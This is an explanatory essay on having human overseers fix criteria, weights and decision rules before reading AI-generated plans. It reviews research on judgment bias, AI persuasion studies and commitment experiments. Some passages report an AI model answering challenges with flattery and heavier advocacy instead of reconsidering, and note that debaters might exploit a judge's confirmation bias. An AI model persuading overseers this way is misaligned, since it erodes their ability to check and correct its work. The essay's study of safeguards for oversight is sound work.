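# Fixing evaluation criteria before human overseers see AI arguments

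## What is fixed in advance and what it is meant to prevent

Pre-commitment, in the review of work by artificial intelligence (AI) systems, means deciding how to judge a piece of work before reading it and committing to judge it that way. For example, before anyone on a committee reads a recommendation it requested from an AI system, the committee writes down what a good recommendation would have to achieve, how much each consideration counts, and what result would lead it to accept. Similarly, some employers settle interview questions and marks before meeting candidates, and some scientists publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before they have results. The shared worry is that people who see the work first will adjust the standard to fit it, often without noticing.

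An overseer is a person who must accept, reject or rank what an AI system produces, such as an official deciding whether to adopt a plan or a contractor rating answers that a company will use for training. Exposure is the moment when the overseer first reads the output or the argument for it. Advance criteria are the standards the overseer has written down before exposure.

Unlike a blood test, which returns only a number, a language model asked for a plan usually also gives reasons for preferring that plan, partly because users ask for reasons and partly because the same system can write both in seconds. Training may also encourage this. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of answers, and Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, pointed out that a system trained this way might have no notion of truth apart from which answers people call best. Such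 a system can produce answers that sound plausible but are wrong in ways that are hard to spot.

In some methods of oversight, the overseer mainly reads AI arguments. In debate, which Irving and Askell describe, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judge picks the winner. Irving and Askell hoped that the truth would have an advantage in such a contest. But they also saw that a judge with strong confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, might accept misleading evidence, and that the debaters' best strategy would then be to exploit that bias.

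### What a panel can settle before exposure

Suppose a panel must choose between the current plan and one that an AI system has written and argues for. Before reading the AI plan, the panel can fix four things.

The panel can fix the criteria it will use to compare the plans. Here it picks quality of evidence, reversibility (how easily it could undo the plan if things went badly) and cost.

The panel can fix its standards of evidence, meaning what counts as support for a claim and how much it counts. It might agree that measured results from a comparable site count heavily, and that a forecast by the AI system counts for little until somebody else has checked it. These agreements naturally belong in a rubric, which lists the criteria and describes what earns each score.

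The panel can fix weights, which set each criterion's share of the total score. Here it gives 40 per cent to evidence, 40 per cent to reversibility and 20 per cent to cost. With each criterion scored from 0 to 10, a plan's total is 0.4 × evidence + 0.4 × reversibility + 0.2 × cost.

Last, the panel can fix a decision rule, which states how scores determine the decision. Changing plans causes disruption that the three criteria do not capture, so the panel resolves to switch only if the AI plan leads by at least half a point. It could also add a floor, a minimum score on one criterion that high scores on the others cannot offset. For example, it could reject any plan that scores below 4 on reversibility, however cheap the plan is.

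Now the panel reads both plans. If it applies the rubric soberly, the plan in use scores 7 for evidence, 8 for reversibility and 4 for cost, for a total of 6.8. The AI plan scores 7, 6 and 9, for a total of 7.0. The panel keeps the plan in use because the AI plan's lead is too small.

### How the standard moves

However, the panel has also read the AI system's case for its plan, and the case is good. The same panel can now reach the opposite decision about the same two plans in three ways.

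| What changes after exposure | Plan in use | AI plan | Lead | Lead required | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.8 | 7.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Keep the plan in use |
| Ten points of weight go from reversibility to cost | 6.4 | 7.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Adopt the AI plan |
| The panel drops the required lead | 6.8 | 7.0 | 0.2 | Any | Adopt the AI plan |
| The panel scores the AI plan's evidence 8, not 7 | 6.8 | 7.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Adopt the AI plan |

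Each change is small and has a respectable explanation. Cost really is a pressing concern this year. A half-point margin does look fussy once one plan is ahead. The pilot study that seemed thin on Monday seems solid after the AI system has explained why its sample was adequate. Post-hoc rationalization means choosing or bending standards to justify a conclusion one already favours, and it does not require dishonesty. Criteria drift, a change in an evaluator's criteria caused by reading the outputs under evaluation, is not always a mistake. It can also be a form of learning, but learning and rationalization feel much the same to the evaluator.

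### What experiments on judgment show

Psychologists have documented these movements, and the best-studied is predecisional distortion: once a person favours one option, they read the next piece of information as more favourable to it than they otherwise would. *The distortion of information during decisions* (Russo, Medvec and Meloy, 1996) found the effect both when people were given a reason to prefer one option at the outset and when a preference developed along the way. Researchers usually present information one item at a time and have people rate each item and state which option is leading before they see the next. In two experiments on consumer choice, *Predecisional distortion of product information* (Russo, Meloy and Medvec, 1998) found that this distortion was roughly twice as large as the better-known distortion that follows a decision, when people justify what they have already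 chosen.

In *Choosing an Inferior Alternative*, Russo, Carlson and Meloy (2006) later tested whether someone who controls the order of information can exploit this. They first had people compare restaurants, then used those comparisons to build each person a pair in which one restaurant was worse by that person's own judgment. When the presentation favoured neither restaurant, 41 per cent chose the worse one, so the pairs were evidently close. When the description opened with information in favour of the worse restaurant, 62 per cent chose it. Those who chose it were as confident as those who chose the better one, and how much distortion they reported in themselves was unrelated to how much they had shown.

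Swings of this size are common. DeKay's review *Predecisional Information Distortion* (2015) reports that changing only the order of the information typically shifts choices by 20 to 30 percentage points from one option to the other. Cash rewards for accuracy do not remove the distortion, which affects even precise numbers. Warnings do not seem to be enough either. In mock trials run by Kurt Carlson and Edward Russo, participants watched the video that Wisconsin shows to prospective jurors, which tells them not to reach hasty conclusions. Newswise reported that 75 per cent of the students then tilted at least some evidence towards the verdict they were leaning to, and that 148 people from real jury pools gave similar results. DeKay notes that studies of physicians, by contrast, found either no effect of order or a stronger pull from the later information, though he suspects that the method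 of questioning affected those results.

The restaurant experiment is the most worrying one for overseers, because an AI system arguing for its plan chooses the order in which it presents information and will normally open with the plan's strengths. Even if the argument contains no deception, a panel that is leaning towards the plan by the end of the first page will read the evidence on the fourth page more kindly.

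Predecisional distortion concerns how people read evidence, while coherence shifts also change how much weight they give each criterion. In *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004) asked 80 students to imagine that they were waiting for job offers. Before seeing any offer, the students rated the desirability of various features, such as a short commute, a private office or a low salary, and the importance of commute, office, vacation and salary. After an unrelated task, they read two offers, each good on two of these dimensions and bad on the other two. The experimenters then made one job more attractive for a reason unrelated to the four dimensions, by placing it in a lively part of town and the other in a dull industrial one.

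When the location favoured the company called Splendor, 92 per cent of the students chose Splendor; when it favoured the rival, 72 per cent chose the rival. Location is a fair reason to take a job, but it also changed the students' opinions of features with no logical connection to it. They came to see the features of the job they took as more desirable than before, and those of the job they turned down as less desirable. Their ratings of how important commute, office and vacation were also shifted to favour their choice, though their ratings for salary did not.

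In a second experiment with another 80 students, Simon and colleagues removed the location and delayed the choice with a story about a possible takeover, so they could collect ratings while people were still undecided. Among students who later chose the rival company, the combined score for desirability and importance moved from −0.11 to −0.23 before they decided, and only to −0.27 afterwards. Among those who chose Splendor, the shift became reliable only after the decision. Importance ratings alone moved reliably only for commute. There is therefore good evidence that weights shift, but less than there is that readings shift, and the movements were modest. The same researchers had found larger shifts in legal cases, where the arguments were more abstract and ambiguous. A dispute over whether a plan is reversible looks more like a legal case than a comparison of salaries.

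These students wrote down their priorities before they saw the offers, and their priorities shifted anyway. Simon and colleagues suggest that a formal scoring procedure could still serve as a benchmark for checking whether, and how far, one's preferences had shifted. Nobody asked the students to apply their earlier ratings to the choice, and without that requirement the ratings were a record of first impressions rather than a pre-commitment.

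The third process, biased assimilation, bears on standards of evidence. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper ran the classic experiment in 1979, and Guess and Coppock (2020) describe and repeat it in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* Lord, Ross and Lepper picked 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of capital punishment from 151 Stanford undergraduates. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it does not. One study compared neighbouring states and the other followed murder rates over time, and the experimenters varied which method went with which finding. The students then rated how well each study had been carried out, on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters gave the pro-deterrence study 1.5 and the other −1.6, while opponents gave them −2.1 and −0.3. The two groups split in the same way when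 they rated how convincing each study was.

Each student first saw a card with a study's result, and only then learned how the researchers had done the study. So when the students assessed the method, they already knew which side the study helped.

Lord, Ross and Lepper also claimed that mixed evidence drives opposing camps further apart. This claim became famous but has not held up. Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure with 118 people online and found almost the same bias in the ratings. Supporters rated the study they liked 3.2 points better made than the other, compared with 3.1 in 1979. But the original study had no control group, and when Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to see different amounts of evidence for each side, both camps moved in the direction of the evidence. People can mark a study down for its conclusion and still learn something from it. Biased ratings are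 still a problem for a panel that scores evidence, though, because they count toward the total.

### What pre-commitment closes and what it leaves open

Pre-commitment closes two of the three routes fairly well. If the panel has recorded weights of 40, 40 and 20 and uses them to work out the totals, enthusiasm for the AI plan's savings cannot raise the weight of cost to 30 per cent. The same goes for the required lead. A panel can still change either number, but that would be a deviation from the recorded plan, and somebody can ask why. None of the three lines of research measured a moving cut-off directly. The case for fixing it rests on the arithmetic of the table and on people's general tendency to tilt whatever they can towards the option they prefer.

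The third route stays partly open. A rubric can define what earns a 7 for evidence, but someone who has read the argument still has to decide whether this pilot study fits the description. In the running example, a single point is enough to change the outcome, so the panel could apply every recorded weight and the decision rule correctly and still reach the conclusion the AI system argued for, with no sign of a problem in its records.

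DeKay describes a 2004 study by Kurt Carlson and Lisa Pearo in which distortion disappeared when people studied detailed descriptions of the attributes, and of the levels each could take, before they faced the choice. Panel members do something similar when they argue over a rubric until they agree on what a 7 looks like. This is a single result, and DeKay notes that other countermeasures have worked in some cases and failed in others, so it deserves some caution. The capital punishment experiment suggests another measure, scoring a study's method before learning what the study found. Neither measure helps a panel handle a consideration that nobody foresaw or detect a false figure in the argument. If the panel wrote poor criteria, committing to them firmly makes that problem worse.

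### Whether AI arguments have this effect

Fixing the criteria in advance matters mainly because evidence suggests that many overseers cannot easily dismiss an AI system's arguments for its own work.

Walsh's MIT Sloan School of Management article *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants who tried to check the answers of GPT-4, a 2023 model. The consultants had to recommend one of a fictitious company's clothing brands for investment, and the researchers logged 4,339 prompts. When the consultants asked for justification, the model produced more figures and detail in support of its original answer. When they pressed further, its replies added apologies, flattery and promises of greater transparency, but its conclusion did not change. When they raised more doubts, the replies used a wider mixture of appeals to credibility, logic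 and rapport. Guidance on AI use tells people to question the output, but in this study questioning produced more advocacy. A panel that fixes its criteria in advance would therefore face more argument with every follow-up question, and its standard could slip each time.

The consultant study records what a model wrote. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest head-to-head comparison of how far such writing and skilled humans move people's opinions, with four experiments covering 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The researchers preregistered all four, putting their hypotheses and analysis on a dated public record before they knew the results. In the first, people in the United Kingdom rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, and rated it again.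 Some of the humans were elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had helped choose the topics, had spent an average of eight paid hours on research and could win bonuses. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In the pooled results, 48 per cent of people who initially opposed the policy supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of humans.

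The source of the advantage matters as much for oversight as its size. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI system to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over debaters who had since had coaching fell to zero. The advantage seems to come from the quantity of information. In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford discusses research that compared several prompting strategies and is reassured by a similar finding, that the models have no magic words and persuade as people do, by citing evidence and making arguments. He is right that this is better than the alternative, since a reader who changes his mind because of good information has not been manipulated. But more information is not the same as better evidence, and a panel that scores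 a plan's evidence after reading forty well-organized claims in its favour may easily mistake one for the other. A written standard that says which kinds of claim count, and how much, is meant to prevent that mistake.

An overseer's decision is an action, and AI systems can influence people's actions as well as their opinions. In one experiment in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a conversation with an AI system made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. The effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated, so a panel member's sense that they have not been persuaded may be poor evidence of what they will sign.

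These were members of the public talking about politics, with no duty to check anything. Two other studies had people act as judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people with strong prior beliefs about COVID-19, half in line with the scientific consensus and half sceptical of it. Each judge first recorded whether a factual claim was true or false and how confident they were. They then went through three rounds with either a single AI adviser, which argued for an assigned answer that was right half the time, or two AI debaters on opposite sides, and gave a final verdict.

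In 140 sessions, the judge began with the right answer and the single adviser argued for the wrong one. Only 49.3 per cent of those judges still had the right answer at the end. Some of that loss is noise, since about a tenth of the judges who began right dropped the right answer even when the adviser supported it. Argument also helped, as 74.7 per cent of judges who began wrong switched to the right answer when the adviser argued for it. But if a false argument can overturn half of correct verdicts, that is a serious problem for anyone relying on human sign-off. Judges whose prior beliefs matched the scientific consensus did worst, with 39.5 per cent keeping a correct answer against a mistaken adviser, compared with 60.9 per cent of sceptics.

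The judges wrote down a verdict beforehand, which they were free to revise and should have revised if given good evidence. They did not write down what evidence would justify a revision. Advance criteria would have specified that, so this was not a failed trial of pre-commitment.

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) studied overseers who had time to check an AI's answers. In the study, 106 freelancers each received 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants first stated how probable they thought each of two answers was. They then saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. After the research, they were more confident in the model's answer than before, even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller for wrong answers.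 They finished with about 74 per cent correct, while agreeing with the model every time would have scored 75.

Their written explanations suggest how this happened. Many had looked for something that contradicted the model, found nothing, and counted that in the model's favour. This is a bad standard of evidence in fields where a layperson would struggle to recognize a contradiction, and people seem to have adopted it after exposure to the model. A panel could rule it out with one line in its rubric saying that a failed search for objections earns no points.

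Letting the overseer hear the other side has helped somewhat in these studies. Rahman and colleagues' judges went from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent correct when they heard two debaters, while judges with a single adviser slipped from 61.4 to 60.0. In the longer version of their paper, Recchia and colleagues (2025) report a study of 192 people in which showing the model's arguments for both answers improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong, but not overall. Both remedies change what the overseer reads without changing the overseer's standards.

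None of these experiments tests pre-commitment against an AI argument, though someone may have run such a test elsewhere. A direct test would have one group of overseers fix criteria, standards of evidence, weights and a decision rule in advance, while another group fixed nothing. Both groups would then read the same AI-written case, in a sound version for some overseers and a flawed version for others. The experimenters could see whether the first group resisted the bad arguments without also resisting the good ones. In the work described here, the argument for pre-commitment with AI instead combines two separate findings, that people's standards move towards the option they are coming to favour and that AI arguments are very good at getting people to favour an option. The closest thing to a direct test is a hiring experiment in which Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen had people commit to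 criteria before they saw the candidates.

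## Experiments on committing to criteria first

### Criteria that fit the favoured candidate

The hiring experiment was the last of three that Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) reported in *Constructed Criteria*, and the first two explain why they went on to test commitment. In those two, participants who favoured men for a job did not do so because they saw the applicants differently, for example by reading toughness into a man's file that they would have missed in a woman's.

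In the first experiment, people assessed a male or female applicant for police chief, who was described as either streetwise with little formal education or educated with little street experience. The applicant's sex did not affect the strengths and weaknesses people saw, but it changed what they thought the job required. They rated education as more important when a male applicant had it than when he lacked it, but showed no such shift in favour of female applicants. In a second experiment, on a post in women's studies, people shifted the criteria in favour of the female applicant instead. People who shifted the criteria in the man's favour also tended to regard themselves as more objective, so asking evaluators whether they have been fair is a poor way to detect this bias.

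The third experiment, with 117 people, tested commitment. Some participants committed themselves to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's sex, and the rest did not. The men among them gave these average ratings:

| | Male applicant | Female applicant | Male applicant's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without commitment | 6.06 | 4.53 | 1.53 |
| With commitment | 5.07 | 5.31 | −0.24 |

Committing to criteria first removed the male applicant's lead. He lost a point and the woman gained about three-quarters of a point, so the men judging them had not just become stricter with everyone. This suggests the freedom to choose criteria afterwards caused at least part of the discrimination.

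This result is more encouraging than that of the job-offer experiment by Simon and colleagues, in which students stated their priorities in advance but did not commit to them.

The evidence is thin, though. The key statistic is the interaction, which measures whether commitment changed the preference for the man. Its p-value was .04, which means that if commitment had no effect, chance alone would produce a result at least this strong about once in 25 attempts. The groups were also small, averaging about 15 people each after the 117 participants were divided by commitment, the applicant's sex and their own sex.

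### What a replication left standing

In 2020, Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, including Uhlmann, revisited this work in *Creative destruction in science* with a sample large enough to detect small effects. They combined materials from the first of the 2005 experiments with materials from a 2007 follow-up, in which making people feel objective had led them to rely more on sexist beliefs.

The original pattern did not replicate. Men now slightly preferred the female applicant for police chief, by 0.13 standard deviations, and their preference was stronger when the experimenters had made them feel objective. Women showed no consistent preference. Of 194 researchers who forecast the results, 184 expected male evaluators to discriminate against the female applicant. Tierney and colleagues think the likeliest explanation is that participants now recognise such studies and favour the woman to avoid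 looking sexist, since people who had taken part in a similar study before were more likely to favour her. Participants who sincerely rejected sexism were also more likely to favour her.

The effect on participants' criteria matters more for pre-commitment than which applicant they preferred. Overall, the applicant's sex did not shift the criteria, which substantially weakens the case for pre-commitment, since it is meant to prevent such shifts. However, participants who thought themselves highly objective did construct criteria that suited the applicant's sex, and these favoured the woman. This looks like the 2005 mechanism working in the opposite direction, but it comes from only part of the sample, so the overall result deserves more weight.

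Tierney and colleagues did not repeat the commitment experiment, so the evidence for its result is still a single small study from 2005. That evidence is now weaker, since the bias that commitment removed no longer appears reliably with these materials. A straight repeat today might be uninformative, because commitment can only remove a preference that exists, and an experimenter would need several thousand participants to show that it removes one of 0.13 standard deviations. A better test would try commitment in a setting where people's standards still shift.

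### Committing to a standard of evidence

Charles Ebersole found such a setting in research on child care. The final study of his doctoral dissertation, *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs* (2019), involved people who already had views on whether young children do better at home or in day care. Some were parents who had made that choice, and others expected to make it one day. They read about scientific studies that compared the two kinds of care by different methods. One was random assignment, in which chance decides which children receive which care. The other was statistical matching, in which researchers compare children who received different care but are similar in their recorded characteristics.

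Some participants said which method they considered more valid before they learned what the studies had found. Those who did not do this thought worse of a study's method when its result contradicted their beliefs, as the students in the capital punishment experiment had. Ebersole reports that among participants who committed first, initial beliefs were no longer related to how they evaluated the evidence. Tierney and colleagues, who reanalysed the data, also write that commitment eliminated the effect, though they use the milder word "attenuated" in their summary of the results. Even if the effect was only attenuated, this is stronger support than the hiring experiment offers, because the sample was large, Ebersole had preregistered the prediction, and the bias he set out to remove did appear.

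The design also separated what people believed from what they wanted. Some parents thought home care was better for children but used day care, or planned to, so they had reason to hope they were wrong. An earlier experiment of this kind had found that such people side with their hopes, but in Ebersole's data they sided with their beliefs. Committing to criteria first therefore had no wishful thinking to remove, and the study does not show whether writing down standards would restrain an overseer who badly wants a plan to succeed.

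Some of the bias may have been justified. A study that contradicts much of what one has good reason to believe is more likely than usual to contain a mistake, and Tierney and colleagues acknowledge that judging new evidence by prior beliefs can be rational. But this only justifies suspecting an error in a particular study. People had said in advance whether random assignment is generally a better method than matching, and a surprising result is no reason to change that answer.

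Those who had committed changed their beliefs more in response to the evidence, although commitment might be expected to make people stubborn. Ebersole's earlier studies suggest why. People did a hard anagram task and reported a prediction of their score either before or after it. Predictions made beforehand were further from the actual scores, and the people who made them revised their opinion of their own verbal ability more. Those who reported a "prediction" afterwards had shifted it towards their actual score, so they had little to learn from. Further studies indicated that the extra revision came from the larger gap between prediction and result, not from people misremembering how they had first rated themselves. A panel that writes down what it expects of an AI plan could benefit in the same way, because it could see when the plan had surprised it.

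None of this shows that the committed parents judged the studies well. A parent who decided in advance that matching beats random assignment and then applied that standard evenly to welcome and unwelcome results would count as a success in this experiment. Researchers need a task with right answers to find out whether commitment also makes judgments more accurate.

### Whether people can write a good rule

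Roy, Jaeger and colleagues (2024) used such a task in *A contest study to reduce attractiveness-based discrimination in social judgment*. They invited researchers to submit methods for reducing bias and tested all 30 entries on the same task, with more than 20,000 people over four rounds. Entrants could see the task and its materials in advance. Their methods had to take less than seven minutes and could not alter the task or mention physical attractiveness, the source of the bias.

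Participants admitted or rejected 64 applicants to an imaginary honour society, having been told only to accept about half and to choose the more qualified. Each application had a photograph and four qualifications: grade averages in science and in the humanities, each out of 4, an interview score out of 100, and recommendation letters rated bad, fair, good or excellent. The experimenters put all four qualifications on a four-point scale, dividing the interview score by 25 and counting good letters as 3 and excellent letters as 4, then added them up. The more qualified half of the applicants totalled 14 and the other half 13. For example, an applicant with 3.8 in science, 3.3 in the humanities, good letters and an interview score of 97.5 had a total of 3.8 + 3.3 + 3 + 3.9 = 14. Participants did not know this formula.

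This design measures each participant's sensitivity and acceptance threshold. Let H be the share of more qualified applicants the participant accepts, and F the share of less qualified applicants they accept. Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no judgments, converts each share into a z-score, its position on the normal curve. Sensitivity, the ability to tell the two groups apart, is z(H) − z(F), and in this task it tracks accuracy almost exactly. The acceptance threshold is −½[z(H) + z(F)], and a lower threshold means a more lenient judge. Bias is the threshold for less attractive applicants minus the threshold for more attractive ones. In the second round, people who received no intervention had a threshold of 0.02 for less attractive applicants and −0.10 for more attractive ones, a bias of 0.12 in favour of good looks.

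Eight entries gave participants criteria or had them produce their own. The table compares these entries with no intervention and with a practice-only entry. A dash means Roy and colleagues did not retest the entry.

| What participants did first | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 2 | Bias, round 1 | Bias, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.5% | 67.8% | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Wrote a minimum for each qualification | 65.4% | – | 0.07 | – |
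| Named the information they should focus on | 66.2% | – | 0.09 | – |
| Wrote thresholds after learning the range of scores | 67.3% | 66.7% | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Wrote a rule after estimating the average scores | 65.7% | 67.4% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Wrote a rule using one qualification | 66.2% | 65.0% | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Learned a rule with a "reasonably close" clause | 65.3% | 64.5% | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Learned to accept anyone above average overall | 74.6% | 73.7% | 0.03 | 0.01 |
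| Learned a two-out-of-three rule | 79.5% | 80.3% | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Practised with feedback but no rule | 67.9% | 69.2% | 0.07 | 0.08 |

Ariella Kristal submitted the entry closest to pre-commitment as a review panel might practise it. Participants tried the task on other applicants, read about the benefits of pre-commitment, wrote a minimum for each of the four qualifications and agreed to accept only applicants who exceeded all four minimums. The procedure had no reliable effect on accuracy or bias.

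The form of the rule may have been part of the problem. It set a minimum for every qualification, but in this task any strength could make up for any weakness. A participant who required at least 3.3 in science would have rejected the second applicant described above, who had excellent letters and was exactly as qualified as the first.

Kristal's result does not directly contradict the hiring experiment. Uhlmann and Cohen's participants changed their criteria to suit an applicant they favoured, and committing to criteria first prevented this. Kristal wanted to know whether commitment would also work on biases that arise in other ways. Someone who sees an attractive face and a row of numbers, and has a few seconds to decide, may make mistakes without changing their criteria.

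Another entry used a stronger reminder. Participants learned the range of scores, decided what an applicant would need, and wrote their criteria both on the screen and on a sheet of paper that stayed in front of them throughout. Bias fell in the first round, but the effect disappeared in the second. Roy and colleagues ran the second round with new participants because, with 30 entries and two measurements of each, chance alone should make a few useless entries look effective. A written record is necessary for checking a review later, but keeping one in view did not reliably change people's decisions in this experiment.

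The most successful of the self-written rules came from Erika Kirgios, Linda Chang and Edward Chang. Participants first saw each application for one second and had to estimate the average score on each qualification. They then completed the sentence "I will only accept candidates if…" and saw their rule again before starting. Bias fell in both rounds, while accuracy did not change. Roy and colleagues suspect that having to learn the averages trained people to look at the qualifications rather than the faces.

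One participant's rule shows why accuracy did not improve. It required one grade average above 3.5 and the other above 3.1, letters that were at least good, and an interview score above 77. Someone who applied it perfectly would have been right 67.2 per cent of the time, about as often as people with no rule. Following it would still have some value, because the mistakes would depend less on the applicant's face.

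Michael Norton, Joseph Vandello and John Darley argued in 2004 that when qualifications are ambiguous, people can weigh them in whatever way justifies a biased choice. To limit this, Balbir Singh and Joshua Correll had participants pick the one qualification they thought most relevant and write a rule based on that alone. This reduced bias in both rounds, but it also made people less accurate in the second. Accuracy depended heavily on the cut-offs they chose. One participant accepted only applicants with interview scores above 85, a rule that gives 62.5 per cent accuracy when applied without error. A cut-off of 75 would have given 71.9 per cent. Another participant's rule, rejecting anyone below 3.3 in science, would have given 54.6 per cent, little better than chance.

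### Good rules that people could apply

The two entries that greatly improved accuracy gave participants the rule to use. Bastian Jaeger and Anthony Evans told participants to accept anyone who met at least two of three conditions: a science average above 3.3, excellent letters, and an interview score above 80. Participants practised on three applicants and learned whether they had applied the rule correctly. Accuracy rose by about 13 percentage points in each round, or roughly eight more correct decisions out of 64, and bias fell as well. Both applicants described earlier meet the rule, although they have different strengths. People who used the rule ignored the humanities average, a quarter of the relevant information, yet did much better than people who tried to use all of it.

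The other successful rule, from Kate Turetsky, matched the true standard more closely but worked less well. She gave participants the average score on each qualification, told them to accept applicants who were above average overall, and provided eight practice cases with feedback. Anyone who put the four scores on a common scale and added them correctly would have made no mistakes, because every qualified applicant had a total of 14 and every other applicant had 13. But participants had to do this in their heads, with grades out of 4 and interviews out of 100, and only about 74 per cent of their decisions were correct. They also became too strict, accepting 39 per cent of applicants when half were qualified. A panel choosing between an exact rule and a simpler one should consider which its members will apply, or use a spreadsheet for the arithmetic.

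A supplied rule can also do harm. Xin Yang and Arin Korkmaz told participants to accept applicants with a science average above 3.5 and an interview score above 75, and to accept those "reasonably close" to these marks if their humanities average was above 3.5. Participants practised on 16 cases with feedback. Their bias fell in both rounds, and so did their accuracy. Yet if "reasonably close" means 3.3 in science and 70 in the interview, applying the rule consistently gives 70.3 per cent accuracy, a little above what people manage unaided. Roy and colleagues conclude that the rule was either too complicated to apply each time or so vague that participants decided for themselves what counted as close.

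Roy and colleagues dropped this entry and the single-qualification rule from later rounds because, although both had reduced bias, they increased the total number of unfair decisions. This choice is reasonable, but it depends on what one is trying to prevent, since spreading mistakes more evenly has some value when they would otherwise all benefit the same party. For an overseer comparing AI plans, making fewer errors in favour of the more persuasive plan would not make up for making many more errors overall.

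The contest helps separate the effect of committing to a rule from the effect of having a good one. Participants who wrote their own rules had committed to them, at least nominally, but at best they showed a modest fall in bias and no gain in accuracy. Pooling the three rounds that used the same task, Roy and colleagues estimated that the Kirgios entry reduced bias by 0.16 standard deviations and had an effect of 0.02 on sensitivity, which is indistinguishable from zero. The two-out-of-three rule reduced bias by 0.23 standard deviations and improved sensitivity by 1.35, so nearly all of its extra benefit was in accuracy.

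The effect of practice is harder to isolate. Participants in one entry worked through 32 cases with feedback but received no rule, and their sensitivity improved by only 0.19 standard deviations, so practice alone did not lead people to discover a good rule. No entry supplied the two-out-of-three rule without its three practice cases, so how much those cases contributed is unknown. They may have mattered a great deal, because a participant who had misread the rule would have found out before the decisions counted. The "reasonably close" rule failed even with more than five times as many practice cases, which suggests that practice does not make up for a badly worded rule.

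Warning participants about bias was not an effective substitute for giving them a rule. Seven entries told participants that their judgments might be biased and urged them to be objective, but none had a reliable effect. One described how orchestras hold auditions behind a screen and invited participants to cover each applicant's face with a hand. Doing so would have completely removed a participant's bias, but the results did not change. More than four in five people in the groups without an intervention believed that looks had not affected their decisions, so participants invited to cover the faces may have seen no reason to do it.

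### How far the results extend

The later rounds make it less likely that these results are specific to one task. In the third round, applications also carried a Democratic or Republican party logo, and all 2,006 participants belonged to one of those parties. Without an intervention, participants favoured applicants from their own party more strongly than they favoured attractive applicants. Both of the successful supplied rules greatly reduced the political bias and removed the measurable effect of looks, although neither rule mentioned politics or appearance. The rules that participants wrote for themselves after estimating the averages weakened the political bias, but this time they did not reduce the bias towards attractive applicants.

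The fourth round tested 2,162 people who said they had experience of hiring. They were as biased as the other participants and responded to the rules in much the same way. The two-out-of-three rule again produced a very large gain in sensitivity, of 1.46 standard deviations, while the self-written rule again reduced bias without reliably improving accuracy.

A more serious limit, which Roy and colleagues acknowledge, is that the successful rules relied on the task having correct answers. They note that an effective rule could be worked out backwards from the way the experimenters had defined a qualified applicant. An overseer who must decide whether to adopt an AI system's plan has no such definition. The gain of 13 points is therefore better evidence of how much a good rule can achieve than of what a panel will gain by writing its own. The results with self-written rules are a better guide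 to that, though they may be too pessimistic, because people wrote those rules alone, in under seven minutes, for a task they had just met. A panel with time to test a draft rubric on old cases with known outcomes could discover that a cut-off of 85 is worse than one of 75.

Roy and colleagues also did not check whether participants followed their instructions. When a self-written rule failed, participants may have applied a poor rule faithfully or abandoned a decent one after ten applicants. These failures need different remedies, and readers cannot tell them apart from the accuracy figures alone.

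Nobody argued back in these experiments. The influences on judgment were an applicant's sex, a belief about child care, a photograph or a party logo. By contrast, an AI system defending its plan can attack the criteria, propose better ones or argue that the plan already meets them. The most successful rule in the contest depended on whether an interview score was above 80, which left almost nothing to dispute. A panel scoring the quality of evidence in a plan will rarely have such a clear threshold, and the consultants who questioned GPT-4 found that each challenge brought a longer defence. However, the biases in the contest were small to begin with, and an overseer facing a very persuasive argument has more to gain from anything that limits its influence.

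Another difference is that contest participants lost nothing by ignoring the photograph, because it contained no information about who was qualified. The argument for an AI plan may contain the best available reason to adopt it, possibly one the panel did not think of when it wrote its criteria. In that case, a rule that draws attention away from everything it does not list would make the decision worse.

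## When to bind later judgment and when to leave it open

A panel that commits itself to written criteria may have to ignore a good reason it did not foresee. The statistician I. J. Good generalized this objection in 1967 by proving that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision for someone who updates on it correctly. An overseer who updates correctly should therefore read everything before deciding, because advance criteria could at best lead her to the decision she would have made anyway.

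### What free information is worth

Good considered a person who must choose an act without knowing which of several hypotheses is true. P(Hᵢ) is the probability she gives to hypothesis i, and uᵢⱼ is the value of act j if that hypothesis is true. Before choosing, she can make an observation that will have exactly one of several results, Eₖ. The proof, which Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out step by step, comes down to this inequality:

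Σₖ maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ

The left side is the expected value of observing before choosing, and the right side is the expected value of choosing at once. Someone who chooses at once must pick a single act for all results, while someone who observes first can pick the best act for each. That act is at least as good as the one she would have picked without observing, since she can still pick that one. Summing over all the results gives the inequality. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, compare this to taxation. If every American state adopts the tax regime that suits it best, total income is at least as high as under any single national regime. The two sides are equal only if one act is best whatever she observes.

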